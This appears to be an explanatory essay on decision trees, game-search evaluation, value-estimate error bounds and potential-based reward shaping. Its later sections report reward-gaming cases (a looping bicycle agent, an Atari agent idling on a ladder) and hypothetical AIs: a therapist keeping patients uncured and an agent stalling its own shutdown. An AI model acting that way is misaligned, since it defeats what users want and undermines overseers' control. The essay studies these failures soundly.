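3. **Evaluation.** It plays a game from a new position to the end, in the simplest version by choosing moves at random.
4. **Updating.** It adds the result to the record of every move it followed on the way.

During selection, the program has to divide its effort between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. A common rule is to take the move a with the highest value of

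W(s,a)/N(s,a) + c√(ln N(s)/N(s,a))

Here N(s) is the number of visits to position s, N(s,a) is the number of times the program has chosen a there, and W(s,a) is the number of those games that the player to move went on to win. The first term is the move's success rate. The second is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries the move more often. With c = 1/√2, ten rounds might give these scores:

| Move | Times tried | Wins | Score |
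|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 4 | 1.10 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 0.95 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1.07 |

The program tries A again. If it loses, A's score drops to 0.99 and C's rises to 1.09, so the program returns to C even though C lost its only game.

Random games give a poor estimate of a position's value when one move out of ten wins and the rest lose. Their average score is 0.1, although a good player would win every time. As the tree grows, the program chooses the winning move more often and the average rises towards 1. The search therefore starts with estimates based on random later choices and gradually replaces those choices with better ones.

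DeepMind's program AlphaZero replaces random games with a neural network's estimate of the result (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). The network takes a position and returns an estimate v, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, along with a probability for each move. The search uses the probabilities to focus on promising moves, and uses v where it would otherwise need the result of a played-out game. AlphaZero learned by playing itself. After each game, training moved v closer to the actual result and the move probabilities closer to the choices the search had favoured. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a champion program, although it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

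### How leading engines evaluate positions now

Stockfish has since adopted learned estimates too. In 2024 its developers removed the last hand-written evaluation terms. Version 19, from September 2026, uses a neural network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a network from a rival program, Leela Chess Zero.

The two programs still search differently. Leela uses Monte Carlo tree search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes an alpha-beta search, although Hammond says that Stockfish uses Monte Carlo tree search too. Alpha-beta search works backwards, as Shannon proposed, but skips lines that cannot affect the choice. In Shannon's illustration, once the program has calculated that White's first move is worth 1, it can reject the second move after finding a single reply worth −7. On the fastest hardware, Stockfish can search more than 500 million positions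 a second.

*Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) explains that Leela's developers fit its estimates to the wins, draws and losses in games the program played against itself. The estimates therefore predict what happens when players of Leela's strength continue from a position, which may differ from the result of perfect play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new network design made Leela over 100 rating points stronger and helped it beat Stockfish in major tournaments, although Stockfish still usually finishes first. A good enough estimate can also replace a lot of looking ahead. The paper notes that networks trained on a strong program's evaluations can play at grandmaster level with no search.

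### Trees with parts cut off

Hammond extends the theory of complete trees, where working backwards gives each tree T a value v(T), to trees too large for anyone to analyse fully. The agent cuts the tree at certain points and removes everything beyond them, leaving a truncated tree. Each cut becomes an end point with no consequence attached, so the agent assigns it a number, which Hammond calls a subjective evaluation. This number is the agent's estimate of the v that a full analysis of the missing part would have given. The agent then works backwards as usual.

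The economist Herbert Simon had argued that people with limited time and computing power settle for an option that is good enough. Hammond applies this idea to the tree instead. The agent settles for a tree with enough detail, then chooses the best option in it. After each decision she repeats three steps:

1. She discards the parts of the tree that she can no longer reach.
2. She uses the effort this saves to add detail to what remains.
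3. She takes the best option at the first choice point of the new tree.

Hammond thinks the decision-maker should often add detail to the tree before the first decision as well. An agency might compare the cost of deepening a village well with the value of the extra water, and then realise that the well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It would then add that bad outcome to the tree, along with the option of paying for a groundwater survey first.

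Hammond's example of someone failing at the second step is Vladimir Kramnik, who was world chess champion when he played the program Deep Fritz in 2006. On his 34th move in the second game, Kramnik moved his queen and overlooked that Deep Fritz could checkmate him on the next move. Many far weaker players would have seen it. Kramnik said afterwards that he had calculated this line when choosing his 29th move and rechecked it after every move since. Hammond suggests that Kramnik had become fixed on a plan and never revised his picture of the game. With the black king one square to the left, the same check would not have been mate, because the king could have captured a knight and escaped.

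Kramnik said he could not explain the mistake, so this is only one reading of it. If it is right, he rechecked the same tree, and each check made him more confident in a line that left out White's reply.

### Possibilities nobody listed

An agent who truncates her tree leaves out possibilities she knows about, but others may never have occurred to her. Hammond retells the story of Ulysses as a series of growing trees. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past the Sirens' island and a slow detour. Their tree did not include death on the island, even as an unlikely outcome. The sorceress Circe adds that outcome for Ulysses, then the option of blocking the crew's ears with wax, and finally the option of tying him to the mast so that he can listen.

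Hammond calls a tree that grows like this "enlivened". It can grow at an end point, where new choices or events turn out to follow, or partway along a branch, where something unexpected diverts the agent onto a new path. Hammond's theory is for an agent who expects surprises but can't say what they will be. The agent adds a branch for "something else happens", with a probability and an estimated value. She would just have a larger ordinary tree if she could describe all the growth in advance, and she could do nothing about the growth if she had no idea it might happen.

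Suppose the woman choosing between the job and the course thinks there is a 0.1 chance that next year will go in some way she hasn't imagined. Let such a year be worth x to her after the course and y after the job. Using the original continuation values of 18 and 10, her options are worth:

- course: 4 + 0.9 × 18 + 0.1x = 20.2 + 0.1x
- job: 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1y = 19 + 0.1y

The course is still better unless y exceeds x by more than 12. She can judge that so large a difference is unlikely without knowing what the surprise would be.

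This calculation keeps the odds of passing at four to one if nothing unexpected happens, so the probabilities of a pass, a fail and a surprise are 0.72, 0.18 and 0.1. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø call this rule reverse Bayesianism. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson object that becoming aware of a new possibility can change the odds among the old ones. For instance, if the woman discovers that the exam might include an oral test, she may start to doubt how well she understands the written one. Hammond takes cases like this to show the limits of the kind of tree he studies.

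When an agent is unsure what her estimates should be, averaging the possible values can be wrong. Suppose the asset target of Hammond's two-period consumer is equally likely to be 10 or 20, and missing the higher target would be three times as bad as missing the lower one by the same amount. The consumer should then aim for (1 × 10 + 3 × 20)/4 = 17.5 rather than the simple average of 15.

Hammond's argument justifies how the agent uses her numbers. If she accepts his premises for complete trees, she should treat the estimates at the cuts like any other utilities, weight them by probability and choose the action with the highest total. But an agent who put a 0 at every cut, and so ignored everything beyond it, would meet this standard as well as the best chess program does. Hammond acknowledges this gap and says that a fuller kind of rationality would require the estimates to be justified,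 along with the agent's utilities and probabilities.

He suggests two ways to improve the estimates. One is Monte Carlo tree search, which works well in chess because a program knows the rules and can play millions of games. Nobody can simulate a career that way, though the woman could ask people who have taken the course how things went for them. The other is scenario planning, in which a firm picks a few possible futures that matter most to its decision, not just the most likely ones, and works through them in detail.

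Neither helps much with what the philosopher L. A. Paul calls transformative experiences, such as having a first child, which can change what people want and teach them things they could not have learned otherwise. Hammond rightly argues that an enlivened tree can include these experiences, but the agent still has to assign a value to the new branch, and Paul argues that the agent has no good way to find it.

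### What a bad estimate can cost

Suppose an agent's estimate of V is never off by more than ε in any situation, and that she always takes the action that looks best one step ahead. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that, compared with acting optimally, she loses at most

2γε/(1 − γ)

The bound follows because she may overrate the situation her chosen action leads to by ε and underrate the one the best action leads to by ε. Both situations lie one step ahead, so their values are discounted by γ and she can lose up to 2γε from a single choice. She can make the same mistake at every later step, with the loss shrinking by a factor of γ each time. The total is 2γε(1 + γ + γ² + ...), which equals the bound. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.5, she can lose at most 0.9 from one choice but up to 9 from all of them.

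A loss this large is possible. Imagine a worker who decides each year whether to spend it in town A, which pays 0.9, or in town B, which pays nothing. The following year the same choice is open from either town. Choosing A every year is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, so the true continuation value is 9 in both towns. The worker, however, estimates it at 8.5 in A and 9.5 in B:

- A: 0.9 + 0.9 × 8.5 = 8.55
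- B: 0 + 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55

The options tie, so the worker may choose B every year and get nothing, losing the full 9.

The loss grows with the horizon because the same error can affect more choices. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the bound from 9 to 99. Mastin and Jaillet note that similar bounds hold for undiscounted problems with a fixed number of steps. With n choices, the reasoning above gives 2ε(n − 1), since the last choice needs no estimate. For a chess program with 40 moves to make and estimates within 0.05 of the true result, the bound is 3.9. A win and a loss differ by only 2, so the bound guarantees nothing, and the evidence that chess programs estimate well has to come from their results.

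The loss is usually much smaller than the bound. If every estimate is too high by the same amount, the order of the options doesn't change and the agent loses nothing. Errors also can't change a choice if the best action is ahead by more than 2γε. Searching further ahead helps too when the future is discounted, because the errors are then discounted more. Looking ten steps ahead instead of one reduces the bound in the example from 9 to about 3.5.

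Singh and Yee point out that a small loss in value can still be a serious failure. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 40 steps away, then with γ = 0.9 that reward is worth only 0.015 now, so an agent that never reaches the goal loses almost nothing by this measure.

### Signs of a poor estimate

An agent can't calculate ε without knowing the true values, but she can search one step further and see how her estimates change. If the worker recalculates each town's value from the options available there, both come to 8.55, up slightly from 8.5 for A and down from 9.5 for B. A is then worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 8.55 = 8.60 and B only 0.9 × 8.55 = 7.70, so the worker, who was indifferent before, now clearly prefers A.

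Singh and Yee use this check to limit the error: if one more step changes no estimate by more than δ, then ε is at most δ/(1 − γ). In the example δ is 0.95, so the limit is 9.5, far above the true error of 0.5. The limit can therefore be large even when the error is small, but if δ is tiny and γ is not too close to 1, the error must be small. This holds only if the check covers every situation. A choice that stays the same after one more step may still change later, as when Black's capture of the queen looks good until the search reaches checkmate. If two options are nearly equal, a change from one to the other may not matter.

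Without discounting, another sign of a wrong estimate is that the utility received so far plus the continuation value tends to rise or fall over time. By Bellman's equations, a correct estimate already allows for good and bad news in the right proportions, so this total should stay the same on average. The woman's 22 for the course is the probability-weighted average of the totals she may have after the exam, 24 and 14. One student who ends up with 14 may just have been unlucky. But if a hundred similar students start at 22 and finish with an average of 19, the estimate is wrong. They may have overrated their chances of passing, or a quarter of those who passed may have taken the post worth 5 instead of the skilled one.

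An agent that picks the option that looks best tends to overestimate its value, even when each estimate is right on average. Suppose two moves are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one is too high three times in four, so the higher of the two averages 0.5. With ten such moves, the highest averages nearly 1. Because the agent overestimates at every stage, its estimates can drift downwards as the end approaches. Monte Carlo tree search averages over many positions, which lets some of these errors cancel. AlphaZero's network corrects them more directly by learning from the difference between its earlier estimates and the final results.

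## Counting each benefit once

Even an exact continuation value leads to mistakes if the agent counts it twice. A folded utility already includes the value of everything that follows, so an agent who looks one step ahead can choose the option with the highest utility. If she also plans further ahead, she will add the value of later steps a second time.

Suppose the course is worth only 1 to the woman this year instead of 4, and every other figure stays the same. The continuation values are still 10 for the job and 18 for the course, so the correct totals are:

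- job: 10 + 10 = 20
- course: 1 + 18 = 19

She should take the job. But suppose she writes down 20 and 19, later mistakes them for the immediate utilities of the two options, and plans ahead as usual:

- job: 20 + 10 = 30
- course: 19 + 18 = 37

Double counting makes the course look 7 better than the job, when it is actually 1 worse. A much smaller error would also have misled her. If she gives the future a weight of w, the job comes to 10 + 10w and the course to 1 + 18w, so the course moves ahead once w exceeds 9/8. With the original figure of 4, double counting gives 30 for the job and 40 for the course, instead of 20 and 22. She would then make the right choice without any sign of the error.

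Longer plans make the distortion worse. If each year's immediate utility includes everything that follows, a benefit in the first year counts once, but a benefit in the tenth year counts ten times, once in its own year and once in each of the nine years before it.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Designers of learning programs often deliberately reward the means to a goal. A program that gets a reward only for finishing a hard task may never finish it by accident, and so never learn how. Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, compares the remedy with training a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. Psychologists call this shaping, and researchers in reinforcement learning use the same word for extra rewards that guide a program towards its goal. A dog trainer can keep adjusting the rewards, but it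 is less clear that a programmer can. Parr gives the example of a football robot that gets a reward for reaching the ball and might touch it over and over without ever trying to score.

Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem when they trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal (*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, 1998). In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

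*Policy invariance under reward transformations* quotes an account of this problem with a bicycle and reduces it to four positions in a row. The bicycle loses 1 point for each step between positions and gains 100 for reaching the goal, which it can do from the last position. If each step forward also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward and a step back together earn 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. Since nothing limits the number of steps, riding back and forth forever earns more than reaching the goal. The problem disappears if the bicycle also loses 3 points for each step back, because a step each way then loses 2 points in total, as it did without the bonus.

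### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave this repair a general form. The designer assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from s to s′, it receives its usual reward plus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus leaves the best policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over three steps:

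[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Over N steps, the middle terms cancel and the sum is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it starts in s₀ whatever it does. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) point out in *Calculus on MDPs* that the other term approaches zero in an endless problem if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. The bonus then changes the value of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so it can't change their order. This applies to poor policies as well as the best ones, so the woman could use such a bonus even if she expected to drop the skilled post. In *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) extend the result to games with several players, where the bonus preserves the Nash equilibria, the sets of policies in which no player gains by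 changing only their own policy.

If the problem ends, the last term doesn't vanish by itself. In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) gives an example with two end points. One earns 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the agent starts from a potential of 0, the totals with the bonus are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the end point that earns 0 whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ solves this by setting the potential to 0 wherever the process stops. A chess program that stops searching in the middle of a game still needs its estimate there, because nothing else in its total counts the remaining moves.

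The woman can use this method to make folded utilities safe. She sets the potential of each situation to the most she can still get from it, which is 20 now, 20 after a pass, 10 after a fail or a year in the job, and 0 at the end. This year the job is worth 10 + 10 − 20 = 0 and the course is worth 1 + 18 − 20 = −1 on average. Next year, the best post after a pass is worth 20 + 0 − 20 = 0, and the ordinary job after a fail or a year in the job is worth 10 + 0 − 10 = 0.

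| Numbers she uses | How far she looks | Job | Course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate utilities | both years | 20 | 19 |
| Folded utilities | this year only | 20 | 19 |
| Folded utilities | both years | 30 | 37 |
| Utilities with the cancelling bonus | this year only | 0 | −1 |
| Utilities with the cancelling bonus | both years | 0 | −1 |

With the bonus, she makes the right choice whether or not she looks ahead. In general, if Φ is the true V, an action's expected immediate utility becomes Q(s,a) − V(s), which is 0 for the best action and negative for any other. Researchers call this difference the action's advantage.

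A designer who already knew V would not need the bonus, so designers use an estimate instead. Klassen describes a program that crosses a grid with a penalty of 1 per step and has an 80% chance of moving as intended. The distance to the goal divided by 0.8 is a fair estimate of the remaining penalty, so minus that number makes a reasonable potential. According to Parr, a bad potential can slow learning but doesn't change the best policy. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues, 2025) builds on the method for tasks with infrequent rewards.

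Ng and colleagues also proved that no other form of added bonus is safe in general. Their result, as stated in *Robusta* (2021), a paper on automated machine learning, is that if a bonus does not have the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), then for some transition probabilities and rewards, no policy that is best with the bonus is best without it. For example, suppose there is no discounting and the bonuses around some loop add up to b > 0. If each circuit has a total reward of −b/2 without the bonus, and the agent could stop instead, it should stop, but with the bonus it will circle for ever.

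Other bonuses can still be harmless in some problems, as double counting was when the course was worth 4. A designer who knows the environment well enough can check whether a particular bonus changes the best policy, but partial knowledge may not help. Jenner and colleagues prove that the same form remains the only safe one even if the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that different actions might lead to each of the situations that could come next.

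### Staying at the means

The woman lost only 1 by double counting, because she made the choice once. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a smaller error can produce the worst possible result if the agent can repeat it indefinitely.

They distinguish the true reward r, which expresses what a person wants for its own sake, from a proxy r̂, which the agent maximises. The proxy conflates reward and value if

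cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV

- V is the value of a state under the best policy, including the reward received there.
- β, the degree of conflation, is greater than 0 and at most 1.
- c is a positive number and k is any number. They allow for a different unit and zero point, which don't affect the choice of policy.

If β is 1, the proxy equals the value. The woman made this mistake when she planned ahead with folded utilities, and she would have chosen wrongly for any β above 1/8.

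Marklund and colleagues' main example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The chance of leaving the common state is ε and the reward at the goal is M. With ε = 1/100 and M = 20, the problem looks like this:

| State | True reward | If the agent moves | If the agent stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | reaches the intermediate state with probability 1/100, otherwise remains | remains |
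| Intermediate | −1 | reaches the goal | remains |
| Goal | 20 | returns to the common state | returns to the common state |

A policy is judged by its long-run average reward per step. On each circuit, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns −1 + 20 = 19 in those 102 steps.

Now suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 in the intermediate state and matches the true reward elsewhere. The three policies that matter have these averages:

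| Policy | True average | Proxy average |
|---|---|---|
| Always move | 19/102 = 0.19 | 21/102 = 0.21 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the intermediate state and stay | −1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the proxy will go to the intermediate state and stay there, which gives the lowest possible true average. Any proxy reward above 20/101 (about 0.2) in that state has the same effect.

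A little conflation is enough to produce such a proxy. From the intermediate state, the agent earns 19 over two steps and returns to the common state. Two steps at the average rate would earn 0.37, so the intermediate state is worth about 18.6 more than the common one. A β of just over 0.06 therefore makes staying in the intermediate state the best policy under the proxy.

Marklund and colleagues' first theorem generalises this calculation. If the degree of conflation stays above some fixed positive number, however small, maximising the proxy gives a true average of −1 once M is large enough and ε small enough. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) give the proof in a longer version of the paper. It covers every case in which ε is below a third of that fixed number and M is above 9 divided by the number's square.

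The example shows that a reward for useful intermediate steps can discourage the agent from doing the task as a person would. This can happen when the agent can't visit the rewarding state often but can keep visiting a state that is valuable only for what it leads to. If ε were 1/2 instead of 1/100, a circuit would take only four steps on average. Always moving would then have a proxy average of 21/4 = 5.25, so the same proxy would do no harm. A cancelling bonus would be safe for either value of ε. Without discounting, the agent would gain Φ on entering the intermediate state and lose it on leaving, and each step it stayed would add Φ − Φ = 0.

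### Learning what someone wants from their choices

The proxy can enter the utility by accident. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for healthier ice cream. Similarly, someone who saw the woman take the course at 4 instead of the job at 10 might conclude that she loved studying.

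A common way to learn a reward function is to ask people to compare short sequences of events. The learning method assumes that people are more likely to choose a sequence the more reward it contains. Marklund and colleagues suppose that people also count the value of the state in which the sequence ends. If two one-step sequences start in the same state and end in s and s′, then with σ as the logistic function, which turns a difference into a probability, the chances of choosing the first are:

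- given how the person chooses: σ(V(s) − V(s′))
- according to the learned reward: σ(r̂(s) − r̂(s′))

The reward in the starting state drops out because both sequences share it. With unlimited data, the learned reward fits the choices exactly, so r̂(s) − r̂(s′) must equal V(s) − V(s′). If a chain of such comparisons connects all the states, r̂ equals V plus a constant. This is the second theorem, and it means the method learns values and labels them as rewards.

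The third theorem shows that, with such a learned reward, the agent in the three-state example ends up with a true average of −1 whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). With ε = 1/100 this threshold is about 1.01, so the agent fails for almost any goal worth more than the penalty of 1 on the way to it. With longer sequences, the method learns a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same failure.

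In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues published experiments with arcade games that show something similar. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level, which ends the game. An agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In *Private Eye*, another agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped at the suspect and missed, which Marklund and colleagues attribute to a separate error in the learned reward.

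The other cases are hypothetical. An AI therapist that learned its rewards from transcripts might repeatedly get a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute rather than cure them, because a cured patient would no longer come for treatment. An agent whose owner wanted it to shut down might keep taking steps towards shutting down without ever finishing.

Marklund and colleagues say the first theorem covers only their three-state example and leave a more general one to future work. They also think their definition is too strict for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of r and V. The games support the weaker claim that anticipated rewards can enter a learned function and make an agent perform worse. The games don't show how often this happens, and the theorems can't either, because the damage depends so heavily on how easily the agent can return to the goal.

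### When the reason has gone

Even when no benefit is counted twice, stored instrumental values can also outlast the circumstances that justified them, like the woman's remembered 22 for the course. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who puts his car keys in his pocket so he can drive to a supermarket for chocolate. When he hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, he takes the keys out again, since they were useful only for getting to that chocolate, and orders a chocolate pizza instead. Someone who had stored a high utility for having keys in his pocket would have no reason to take them out.

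A stored value can also be wrong in an unusual case, even though nothing has changed. Getting into the car usually helps the man reach the supermarket, but he wouldn't get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmer's term for a simplification that sometimes fails. When it does, the man has to work out the consequences again.

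A cancelling bonus protects an agent who plans ahead from outdated values too. Take the original problem, in which the course is worth 4, and suppose the skilled post has fallen from 20 to 12 while the potential after a pass is still 20. The woman gains 20 on passing, but next year she loses 20 and receives 12. Leaving aside the potential at the start, which is the same for both options, the course comes to

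4 + 0.8 × (20 + 12 − 20) + 0.2 × (10 + 10 − 10) = 15.6

This is the correct total, and it is below the job's 20. If she looked only at this year, she would still value the course at 4 + 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 22 and wrongly choose it. The theorem guarantees the right choice only if her plan extends to the point where she pays the bonus back.

### Where to keep instrumental value

These faults are the main reason to assign utility only to ends and calculate the value of everything else. An agent who does this counts each benefit once, and when she learns a new fact, her instrumental values change without separate correction. Keeping ends separate from instrumental values also makes disagreements easier to understand. In Yudkowsky's example, two people who both want less crime may disagree about whether banning guns would reduce it. Someone who sees only how strongly each favours or opposes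 a ban may mistake a dispute about facts for one about values.

One objection is that an agent with no utility for eating would starve. Yudkowsky replies that an agent who can plan will eat because it foresees what happens otherwise, just as people open car doors without valuing open doors for their own sake. That is a good answer for agents who can work out the consequences of going hungry, but some can't, and even those who can may not have time to do so before every meal. Marklund and colleagues cite work by Singh and others on evolved reward functions, which often reward means because this speeds up learning. Biologists similarly explain the built-in desires for food and play, which are only indirectly related to leaving descendants.

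Yudkowsky also grants that his simple model, in which an agent assesses every complete course of action, isn't a practical way to compute decisions. Stored values make shortcuts possible. For example, a human planner rejects every plan that begins with shooting herself in the foot, without examining the later steps.

A program can store these values outside its utility function. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2011) compares two programs that use Q-learning. One receives the bonus γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at every step. The other receives no bonus, but its estimate of Q for each action in s starts higher by Φ(s). Q-learning moves each estimate towards a target, which is the reward plus the discounted estimate for what comes next. Raising the starting estimates adds γΦ(s′) to the target and Φ(s) to the estimate being corrected, so the correction changes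 by exactly the bonus. After the same experiences, both programs have therefore made the same corrections. They also choose in the same way if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates for the available actions, as in nearly all the usual methods.

When a program keeps a separate estimate for each situation and action, its designer loses nothing by leaving the bonus out of the rewards. The stored knowledge goes into an estimate, which the program revises as it learns. Wiewiora adds that the bonus may still be useful when situations vary continuously and the program can't list them all.

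A person who stores an estimate still has to decide when to recalculate it. With the original figures, the woman remembers that the course is worth 22 and the job 20. Suppose there is a 0.1 chance that the skilled post has since fallen to 12. The course would then be worth only 15.6, and she would lose 20 − 15.6 = 4.4 by taking it, so relying on the stored figure loses her 0.44 on average. She should check if she would lose less than that by checking, and otherwise use the stored figure. Checking is easier if she has kept the figures behind the 22, because she then has only one salary to look up.
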